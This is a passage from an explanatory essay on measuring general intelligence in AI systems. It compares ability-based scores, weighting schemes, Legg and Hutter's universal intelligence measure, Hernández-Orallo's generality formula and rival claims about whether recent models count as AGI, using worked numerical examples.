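Prunty and colleagues found that workplace activities drew on a shared core of abilities. If leisure drew on the same core, an ability list based on work would cover much of leisure too. But they asked only about work, and two activities can need the same abilities at very different levels. For example, a receptionist and a hostage negotiator both have to understand other people, but the negotiator has to do it much better.

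### Are equal weights fair?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds objects that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. He argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that can't store anything new can't build on its experience, so a zero for storage should lower the overall score more than a zero for speed.

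He proposes to set the weight of each ability with the formula

weight = λ × g-loading + (1 − λ) × structural importance

An ability's g-loading is how closely people's scores on it follow g, and its structural importance is a judgment about how much other abilities depend on it. Each is scaled to add up to 1 across the ten abilities. The weight on the g-loadings, λ, lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so they always count for more than structural importance. His example weights are 14 per cent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for storage and retrieval, and 6 for speed.

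Applying these weights to the scores above raises GPT-5 from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4 from 27 to about 30. This is odd, because Reynolds complained that equal weights overrate systems that can't store memories. But storage counts for only 7 per cent in his example, so GPT-5's zero for storage lowers its total less than it did before. The g-loadings are probably the cause, because an ability can be essential to everyone without separating high scorers from low scorers.

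Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and recommends reporting the equal-weight score next to a range. GPT-5's score, for example, could be anywhere from 43.5 to 70.5 if each ability could have any weight from 5 to 15 per cent. Changing the weights cannot put GPT-4 ahead, however, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities.

The weights within each ability are just as debatable. Planning is worth 1 point in total, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse and half as much as calculus. Someone hosting a dinner needs to plan all evening but will probably never need calculus. By choosing these weights, Hendrycks and colleagues have in effect decided how much hosting counts, although it isn't on their list.

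The main defence in "A Definition of AGI" is that people should look at the ten separate scores as well as the total. In the paper's example, a system with 90 per cent overall and 0 for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. This is good advice for someone who wants to improve a system or choose one for a particular job. But anyone claiming that a system matches people in general still has to decide how low its lowest score may be.

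### Do the tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Psychologists developed their tests for people, and a test can mean something different when a machine takes it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, tested by tasks such as putting a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. Neither got any marks for working memory with sounds. Zhou and colleagues doubt that working memory and processing speed are very informative about AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues give the two a combined 20 per cent of the score.

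Another problem, which Prunty and colleagues point out, is that psychological tests are usually short and models have probably seen them, or something very close, during training. A model might solve the puzzle about Sally's marble because it was trained on hundreds of similar ones, and still fail to notice that a dinner guest has been misinformed about who is coming.

Da Pelo and colleagues warn against assuming that a system which gives the same answers as people produces them in the same way. Centaur's developers had taken its success at predicting people's choices, and its similarities to brain activity, as signs that it resembled human thinking. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary language models some information about the rewards in one of the experiments, a game with two choices per round. On a measure of error where guessing scores 0.69, those models scored between 0.54 and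 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. The comparison is rough because the two teams estimated the error differently. The models also relied heavily on the reward information, since two of them did little better than guessing when the researchers withheld the current round's rewards. Still, the result shows that a system can come close to Centaur's score without Centaur's special training.

Burnell and colleagues have a good reply, which is that they measure what a system can do, not how. A machine that remembers a nut allergy in some inhuman way has still remembered it. The method matters only if it works on the test and fails elsewhere, and testers can check for that. Burnell and colleagues want private questions in several formats, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions. Reynolds would also test again after a delay. If a system scored 70 per cent for reasoning today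 and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow, he would doubt that the first score had measured anything lasting.

Zhou and colleagues offer evidence that ability levels can carry over to new tasks. They used the ability levels each question required to predict which questions 15 language models would get right. This worked better than rival methods, especially on benchmarks that the prediction method hadn't seen. The result supports measuring abilities, but the study tested only language models on benchmark questions, so we don't yet know whether the method would predict how well a robot hosts a dinner.

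### Can a system have every ability and still ruin dinner?

A host often needs several abilities at once. She has to notice that one guest has gone quiet while she is listening to another and watching the sauce. A system might do well on separate tests of planning and reading people but still let the sauce burn while it is listening to a guest.

Defenders of ability lists know about the problem. Burnell and colleagues added their two composite faculties partly because of it, and Hendrycks and colleagues include some tasks that combine abilities. Burnell and colleagues also say that testing abilities is no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do, and that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-life performance.

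A system can also do an activity without an ability that people would use for it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". Their main example is a model that makes up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading everything it needs each time. They consider this a brittle illusion of generality, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a job lasts weeks and there is too much to reread.

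That is a fair criticism of a system that has to work on one project for months, but it's less convincing for a dinner party. A forgetful host who writes down her guests' allergies and checks the list before she shops isn't faking anything, and her guests are as safe as they would be with a host who remembers. She would score low on a memory test but high on a test of hosting, which is the better test of whether she can give a dinner party.

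Nobody can test every activity, so a list of abilities would save a lot of work if a system's ability profile could predict its performance on untested activities. To check this, researchers could draw thirty activities at random from a time-use survey, predict from the profile how well the system would do each one, and then run the tests. If the predictions were accurate for payroll but wrong for putting a child to bed, evaluators would have to test the latter directly.

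## Should the list include tasks that no human does?

Jobs, games and mental abilities all start from what people do. A machine might be good at something nobody does, such as finding its way by sonar in the dark or spotting a pattern across two hundred variables at once, and a list of human activities would leave that ability out. Some researchers therefore think a general measure should include more than human activities. Legg and Hutter (2007) went furthest in *Universal Intelligence*, counting every task that a computer could set.

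### Every environment a computer can run

Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, it's best to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

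They turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments μ that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
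- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Like the generality score G, this measure multiplies performance on each task by the task's weight and adds up the results. But its list of tasks is infinite, its weights come from the length of programs, and it doesn't use human performance.

An infinite list can't have equal weights, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for using it. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a much longer formula, which Legg and Hutter give, also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

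*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule for choosing which explanation to believe. Even if we accept it, it doesn't obviously follow that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one. Legg and Hutter answer that a test should, on average, reward agents for using the razor correctly, and that weighting environments by simplicity achieves this.

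### Three environments

Suppose only three environments existed, with these invented complexities. A chess program plays perfectly and can do nothing else. A simple learner records which actions have worked after its last few moves.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button that pays when the agent presses it | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
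| Two buttons that pay only if the agent alternates between them | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.6/8, or 0.3, about 300 times as much. Describing the real rules of chess would take far more than ten bits, so the gap would be larger. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for the same reason. They were less sure how people would rank, whose brains are specialised for handling information from human senses, and thought that some learning algorithms might do about as well as people.

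Under these weights, the measure includes every human activity that a computer could simulate, but almost none of them can noticeably change the result. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about the information in twelve typed characters. Describing a payroll office, or a ten-year-old who doesn't want to go to bed, would presumably take far more.

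### The choice of language

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the list is infinite and there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. To be sure we had found it, we would need to know what every shorter program does, and some programs keep running so that we may never learn whether they will stop.

Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggested estimating the score by generating random programs, trying the agent on each and weighting the results by program length. They also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that accounts for running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the score and warned that building a practical test was not straightforward.

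Even a perfect calculation would depend on the reference machine, in effect the programming language we use to describe the environments. Suppose a new language uses a single 0 to mean "chess" and puts a 1 in front of every other program. This language can describe everything the old one could, and no program is more than one bit longer. But chess now takes 1 bit instead of 10, so its weight rises to 1/2, while the weights of the two button games fall to 1/8 and 1/16. The chess program now scores 0.5 and the learner 0.15.

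Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents, but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine, the choice can change scores drastically. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score under the original weights. Under other weights that the definition also allows, AIXI scores as close to the minimum as one likes, and any behaviour that a computer can carry out can score as close to the maximum as one likes. One of their constructions gives most of the weight to a world that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from a chosen policy, which could be to guess one head whatever the coins do. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

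Leike and Hutter see no agreed way to tell a natural machine from a contrived one, which weakens a defender's possible reply that these machines are contrived, though the chess language certainly is. Until somebody finds one, choosing the language also means choosing which activities count.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

If a measure of generality gave every possible problem the same weight, every method would get the same average score. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

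For example, suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and we have to predict the fourth day from the first three. There are 16 possible four-day sequences, because the first three days can go in 8 ways and each can be followed by either "on" or "off". The rule "same as yesterday" is therefore right in 8 of the 16 sequences, as are the rule "opposite of yesterday" and always guessing "on".

The theorem implies that nobody can learn well without assuming something about the problems they will meet. It also means that an evaluator can't avoid choosing weights by counting everything equally. It doesn't rule out general ability, because its conclusion depends on patternless problems being as likely as any others. Hernández-Orallo argues in *I.G.* (2018) that this can't be true of our world, since animals and computers learn in it, and physical laws and other creatures don't behave at random.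 The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because their weights are unequal.

### Success at easy tasks and hard ones

The second measure of generality that Dhar and colleagues used, based on how successes are spread over task difficulty, came from Hernández-Orallo. His own version, which he later refined with colleagues, uses a different formula. If s(h) is the share of tasks that a system solves at difficulty h, then

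capability = the area under the curve of s(h)

spread = √(2M − capability²), where M is the area under the curve of h × s(h)

generality = 1 / spread

Successes on harder tasks add more to M. For a given capability, M is therefore smallest when a system solves every task up to some level and none above it, in which case the spread is 0.

A hypothetical test has difficulty levels from 0 to 10, and half the problems at every level are verbal and half are numerical. An all-rounder solves 90 per cent of both kinds up to level 5 and 10 per cent above it. A specialist solves every numerical problem and no verbal ones.

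| | Solved, levels 0–5 | Solved, levels 5–10 | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 90% | 10% | 5 | 15 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |

The specialist and the all-rounder both have a capability of 5, but the all-rounder is more than twice as general. The formula detects the specialist without labels showing which problems are verbal. A system looks narrow only if it fails at easy problems while solving harder ones, so being unable to do advanced mathematics doesn't lower a person's generality, provided that the mathematics is harder than what they can do.

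This version also avoids the odd result of Dhar and colleagues' formula, which could rate the weaker of two models as more general. If each model solves every task up to its own limit of difficulty and none beyond it, both have a spread of 0 and therefore unlimited generality, and they differ only in capability.

The choice of tasks still matters. If the testers drop the verbal problems, the specialist solves everything that remains. Its capability rises to 10 and its spread falls to 0, so it counts as perfectly general. Hernández-Orallo similarly notes that AI systems that specialise in intelligence tests can be general within the test and useless outside it.

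Measuring generality also requires a definition of difficulty. A program might be able to multiply ten-digit numbers but not recognise a mug. If difficulty means how hard people find a task, the program's generality is low, because it fails at an easy task and succeeds at a hard one. If difficulty means how much computation a task takes, multiplication is the easier task, and the same program looks quite general, though not very capable.

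Hernández-Orallo could calculate the difficulty of one set of puzzles without asking people. His C-test includes letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and the harder a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). The difficulty of a series depends on how long a program must be to produce it and how long that program takes to run. He calculated a capability of 9.86 and a generality of 0.39 from average human results, assuming that people solve everything below level 7 and nothing above 14. These numbers describe how people do on letter series, and other puzzles could give quite different results.

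He also suggests giving each level of difficulty the same weight, so that the simplest tasks don't dominate. Changing the reference machine then shifts each task's difficulty by a limited amount, instead of multiplying its weight. But he accepts that two reference machines could still give very different scores.

### Are people general?

In December 2025, a public argument broke out over whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a New York University researcher and one of the pioneers of modern AI, said they do not. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sets out his side and reports the replies.

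Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people specialists in whatever kept our ancestors alive. We are excellent at walking, seeing and planning, and incapable of most other things, but we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

Some of their examples don't show this. They say that an average adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, but these examples concern how well people do things rather than how many things they can do. They also say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. That may be so, but such a program can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter used chess to make almost the opposite point. If someone changed the rules, they said, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked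 it.

Blind spots are easier to see in a task that nobody would bother to learn. One example is predicting whether a lamp with 20 switches will light, when the settings that light it follow no pattern. The only way to master this task is to memorise what happens at each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) settings. Looking at each one for a second, without sleep, would take 12 days. With 40 switches, it would take about 35,000 years.

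If Goldfeder and colleagues report them correctly, Hassabis and Musk claim that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory. On this view, a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable, including tasks that no human does. They distinguish this from universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in all computable environments.

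Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even roughly equivalent to Turing machines, and say that if they were, finite memory, time and attention would still limit people to "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The rejoinder is right about actual people, since none of us has 35,000 years. Being general in principle is also a weak requirement, because a programmable calculator with unlimited memory could carry out any computation too. Somebody would have to write the calculator's program, though, whereas people can often work out a method for themselves.

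But the argument about slivers implausibly makes a person, a mouse and a calculator equally narrow, since any finite system can handle only a vanishing fraction of an infinite set of problems. Almost everyone would say the person is the most general of the three. To rank them that way, we have to compare them on a smaller set of problems or give some problems more weight, and patternless lamps would get very little weight.

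Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically none. They therefore reject Legg and Hutter's definition as a goal that nobody can reach. This assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But learning to count helps with payroll, cooking and card games, and they accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. Even if no system can reach the top of a scale, the scale can still rank systems.

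### Who decides what is important?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure progress towards it by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's account of learning, but they don't want human performance to be the benchmark.

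Including useful tasks that no human does improves the list for some purposes. For example, the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which matters a great deal to biologists. No time-use survey has a category for this task, so AlphaFold would get no credit under a list of activities drawn from one.

Measuring how fast a system learns still requires a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns to predict protein structures in one day and to fold laundry in 100 days, while another needs 10 days for each. If the two tasks count equally, the first system takes 50.5 days on average and the second takes 10. If protein prediction gets 95 per cent of the weight, the first system's average falls to 5.95 days, which is faster than the second's. A drug company might well choose those weights, but a care home would give laundry more weight.

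Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined usefulness or said how to decide which tasks are important. They suggest economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. The choice doesn't affect their claim that people are specialists, but it does affect their measure, because a system's average learning speed depends on which tasks it has to learn. Using economic value would bring back the problems of counting only paid work. Using agreement would require deciding whom to ask, because programmers would probably list different tasks than parents would.

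The paper is inconsistent about whether a human task must be important to count. Its formal definition covers "any task humans can do", which includes reading a bedtime story, but its summary covers only "anything important that we can do", which may or may not include it.

Their advice to embrace specialisation is mainly about how to build AI. They expect a system that handles both protein folding and laundry to do each worse than a specialist would, unless it contains specialised parts and sends each job to the right one. An evaluator can remain neutral about that, because a household robot that gets both the laundry and the cooking done can do both jobs, even if it passes each to a separate program.

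### A human list that says it is one

Goldfeder and colleagues call human-centred definitions of AGI inconsistent, because a definition limited to human tasks isn't truly general. But "general" usually has an understood scope. We call a hospital general, for example, even though it treats only people. They reply that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think people are fully general may aim only to imitate them. This is a fair warning about research goals, but an evaluator measuring generality can prevent the misunderstanding by stating the scope, for example "matches the median adult on these hundred human activities".

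Hernández-Orallo, who has done much of the work on measuring ability across all possible tasks, says that in practice nobody needs to consider all of them. Researchers can calculate generality for any set of tests they choose, as long as they can measure difficulty. Chollet likewise restricts tests of human-like AI to tasks that matter in human life, and Ying and colleagues' Multiverse gives almost no weight to games that people would never invent.

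There is also a practical reason to keep human tasks separate. The score G uses human performance as its standard, but nobody could master the lamp with 40 switches, so an evaluator would have to define full marks another way, such as getting every answer right.

Suppose an evaluator adds ten tasks that no human does to a list of ten human activities and weights all twenty equally. A person who scores 1 on each human activity and 0 on the rest has a generality score, G, of 0.5. A machine that scores 0.5 on each human activity and 1 on each of the other tasks has a G of 0.75. The machine scores higher overall, even though it scores only half as much as the person on every human activity. If the evaluator reported the machine's scores separately, 0.5 for the human activities and 1 for the other tasks, a reader could see that it falls short of people at what they do and that it can do ten things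 they can't.

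## How much does the verdict on an AI system depend on what is counted?

An evaluator who reports results for each human activity separately still has to combine them before declaring that a machine equals people in general. The table shows, for an invented AI system and six groups of activities, the share of tasks in each group on which the system does at least as well as the people in the comparison.

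| Group of activities | Tasks at or above the human bar |
|---|---|
| Screen-based paid work | 80% |
| Physical paid work | 10% |
| Household paperwork | 70% |
| Housework and care | 5% |
| Games | 50% |
| Making entertainment | 60% |

Evaluators who accept every figure in this table can still give the system very different scores.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
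| Screen-based paid work only | 80 / 1 | 80% |
| The four groups that need no body | (80 + 70 + 50 + 60) / 4 | 65% |
| All six groups | (80 + 10 + 70 + 5 + 50 + 60) / 6 | 46% |
| All six, plus passive leisure scored as zero | (275 + 0) / 7 | 39% |
| All six, combined by a geometric mean | sixth root of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 31% |

Suppose everyone measuring a system's generality had agreed in advance to call it AGI if it scored above 50 per cent. Those who left out physical activities would announce AGI and the rest wouldn't, although they all agree about what the system can do.

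In this example, the important disagreement is over how much weight to give physical activities. The system averages 65 per cent on the four groups that don't require a body and 7.5 per cent on the two that do. If the physical groups get a share x of the total weight, the score is 65 − 57.5x, which drops below 50 once x passes 0.26. The weight given to games matters far less, because the system's score of 50 per cent there is close to its overall average. Doubling that weight raises the six-group score only from 45.8 to 46.4. Evaluators could avoid some arguments by first working out which weights might change the verdict.

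### Zero, not applicable and not tested

The 39 per cent in the table is wrong because it counts watching a film purely for pleasure as a zero instead of "not applicable". A zero means that the system failed at something it could have succeeded at, and it lowers the average. Watching a film for pleasure has no result that a machine could match, so that group should be left out of the calculation, and the right score for the six groups is 46 per cent. If the evaluator counts following the plot instead, the group should get whatever the system scores on that, which may be well above zero.

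The same mistake distorts a geometric mean more, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Adding passive leisure as a zero would reduce the 31 per cent to zero, however well the system did everything else.

A developer might deliberately do the opposite and mark housework and care "not applicable" because the system has no hands. This would raise the system's score from 46 to 54 per cent, past the agreed mark. One way to catch this is to ask whether a person can fail at the activity. Housework applies because people can fail at it, for example by burning soup or shrinking jumpers.

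Often nobody has run the test, and the evaluator should then leave the score blank. If the evaluator adds a seventh group that nobody has tested, the system's true average could be anywhere from 39 to 54 per cent (275/7 to 375/7). The system could therefore either pass or fail at the agreed pass mark.

### Averages that penalise weak spots

Real scores move just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues take a plain average of ten mental abilities, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics help to make up for its zero in storing long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence needs adequate ability everywhere, and recombines the ten scores with a family of stricter averages:

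Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much a strong score can make up for a weak one. Mₚ is the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls towards 0, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5 from the ordinary average, 0.3 from the geometric mean and 0.18 from the harmonic mean, while a system with two scores of 0.5 gets 0.5 from all three. Fourati's coherence score is the average of Mₚ over every p from −1 to 1.

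| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

(The 58 is a point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth so that the formulas don't break down. One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, so the mean would otherwise be zero. Replacing zeros with one thousandth would give about 31 per cent, and one trillionth would give about 4 per cent, so the result depends heavily on a number that has nothing to do with GPT-5. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice, since a zero has a limited effect when p is well above 0.

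Strict averages also reward developers for improving a system's weakest area. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 per cent on memory storage. The ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

Fourati's main argument for being strict is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to store what is learned, so one weak ability can hold back the others. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version of the model, are closer to its coherence score of 24 than to its average of 58. This is weak support, because GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scored 88 per cent on a benchmark of scientific knowledge in the same paper. Fourati would need to explain why general intelligence should be close to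 one result and not the other.

The strict averages give some unreasonable results when applied to people. Someone who is completely deaf and scores 100 per cent on the other nine abilities has an ordinary average of 90 per cent. Their geometric mean is 25 per cent with Fourati's replacement for zero and 0 per cent without it. In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability. An adult who has mastered arithmetic, algebra, geometry and probability but never learned calculus would then score 6 per cent for mathematics.

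Which average is better depends on whether the scores describe parts of one activity or separate activities. A strict average suits abilities that one activity needs together, because someone who plans a dinner well but can't hold a pan still can't cook it. A plain average seems fairer for a list of separate activities, since being bad at chess doesn't make anyone worse at payroll.

The choice of average can also change which of two systems scores higher. Fourati reproduces 17 benchmark results for four models from a report by Google. GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 56.5, but with a geometric mean Claude leads by 42.3 to 39.7. The reversal comes from one benchmark on understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 per cent and Claude 36.2. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads by either method. Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes first by both methods, so the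 choice of average matters only where each model has strengths that the other lacks.

### Which people must the machine match?

All these scores are based on a fixed human standard. To see the effect of changing that standard, suppose another hypothetical system takes five tests, each marked out of 100.

| Test | AI system | Median adult | Median professional | Best in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
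| Filing a tax return | 85 | 50 | 80 | 98 |
| Drafting a contract | 70 | 15 | 65 | 95 |
| Planning a week's meals | 60 | 55 | 75 | 95 |
| Writing jokes | 40 | 20 | 60 | 95 |
| Playing chess | 99 | 10 | 70 | 97 |

The system matches the median adult on all five tests, the median professional on three and the best in the world on one. Its score is therefore 100, 60 or 20 per cent depending on which group it is compared with, even though its answers are the same.

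A professional accountant who is ordinary at everything else would match the professional standard on one test and score 20 per cent. The system's 60 per cent is three times that, although it sounds like a failure to reach human level. If the standard were the best performance in the world, almost nobody would score above 20 per cent, because hardly anyone leads the world in two of the tested activities.

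Definitions that ask for anything a human can do combine the peak abilities of many people, although they sound like a description of an ordinary person. Some writers deliberately compare machines with a group. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. This comparison is reasonable as long as anyone who calls the result "human-level" also states how many humans the machine was compared with.

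A high bar has some merit. Much of what people hope for or fear from AGI, such as new medicines or attacks on computer networks, is work that only a small minority can do, and a system at the level of the median adult would hardly affect it. Anyone concerned with those effects should compare the system with specialists in those fields, but need not also compare it with the best people in unrelated activities such as joke writing.

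The median adult is a very low standard for activities few people have practised, such as drafting contracts or studying chess. An evaluator could instead use the median adult after a month's training, which would reflect what ordinary people can learn rather than what they have already learned. A month is more than enough to learn to fill in a tax form but not to learn contract law, so the evaluator would also have to justify the length of training.

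### One claim, several definitions

Two people can disagree even when they name the same reference group. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows this using the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, which is pieced together from public arguments of 2023 to 2025. The paper sorts definitions of AGI into families by what they count as the achievement and checks the claim against each one, a method it calls DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework).

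| Family of definitions | What counts as the achievement | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a set of tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Doing most paid work in place of people | Undecided without evidence that AI has widely replaced workers |
| Levels | A place on separate scales for breadth and performance | No, the systems were only at the lowest level, "Emerging" |
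| Psychometric | Matching an adult's whole range of mental abilities | No, because of weak long-term memory |
| Learning | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No, the best entry in a 2025 competition solved about a quarter of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |

The levels come from a Google DeepMind framework in which the next level up is "Competent". Another group of researchers thinks AGI should have no single definition, because people value different things in intelligence, and declines to answer yes or no.

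Only the performance family supports the claim, and only conditionally. Aguilera Briones traces the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use that phrase too, but they require a system to match the adult on all ten abilities, while the claim requires it to outperform the adult only on "many" tasks. A listener who knows the stricter standard may think the system has met it.

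Aguilera Briones also rates each family low, partial or high on five criteria, including how precisely it specifies the human standard and whether it fixes the range of tasks before anyone sees the results. The performance family scores low on four criteria, while the psychometric and learning families score high on three. The ratings measure how well each definition would serve as a public standard, so a low rating doesn't show that the definition is wrong about intelligence.

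The count of one yes out of five depends on how the definitions are grouped, so it isn't a vote. Splitting the performance family into one definition for office tasks and one for academic tasks could make it two out of six. Aguilera Briones alone chose, grouped and rated the definitions, and says that other people need to repeat the exercise before anyone relies on it. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. Newer models score close to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the learning family's "no" may no longer hold, unless those models had practised on similar games.

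A supporter of the claim could reply that the strict definitions set the wrong threshold, since a system that does most of what an educated adult gets paid for is general enough, whatever its memory is like. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for a looser definition, but objects that people who announce AGI rarely make that argument and speak as if the evidence had settled the matter.

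### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

After Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026 without defining it, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It first warned that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

Several of the tests have no result for Astra. For the Turing test, the Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 persuaded people that it was human in 73 per cent of conversations in 2025, more often than the actual humans did. The Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers can't explain through its design. Astra would probably do at least as well as its predecessors, but that is a guess.

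The results Astra does have don't share a scale. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3 on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4 on AutomationBench. The average is 64.3 per cent. A score of 100 per cent on these tests means getting everything right, not doing as well as a person. Nearly every adult would score zero on the mathematics, so 97.6 is far above the human level there, while 41.4 on AutomationBench could be above or below it. Until someone gives people the same tests under the same conditions, the average is not evidence either way about whether Astra matches people.

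Astra takes all six of those tests at a computer. According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A model without a body can do at most three of these five things, so Astra couldn't score above 60 per cent on Minsky's list.

Observers who used different standards reached different verdicts. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester decided that Astra met a definition of "competent AGI" that the firm had published 13 months earlier. Because the definition came first, nobody could have fitted it to Astra's results. But Forrester also sells advice on how to prepare for AGI, which is a reason to check its reading of those results. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby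 Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that he wants a system that has read far less than people have but learns and reasons much better. No score on Astra's list could satisfy him, because none measures how much the model had to read first.

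Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to an open-ended range of other things. Language models can also call on other programs for tasks they do poorly. If he is right, evaluators could test language and skip most other activities. Musser notes that people don't work this way, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. The stronger objection is that a model can explain perfectly how to settle a crying baby without being able to settle one. Even if mastering language leads to other abilities, evaluators would still have to test for them.

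### The claim in Nature

The most careful public case that AGI has arrived appeared in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that AI had reached human-level intelligence. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

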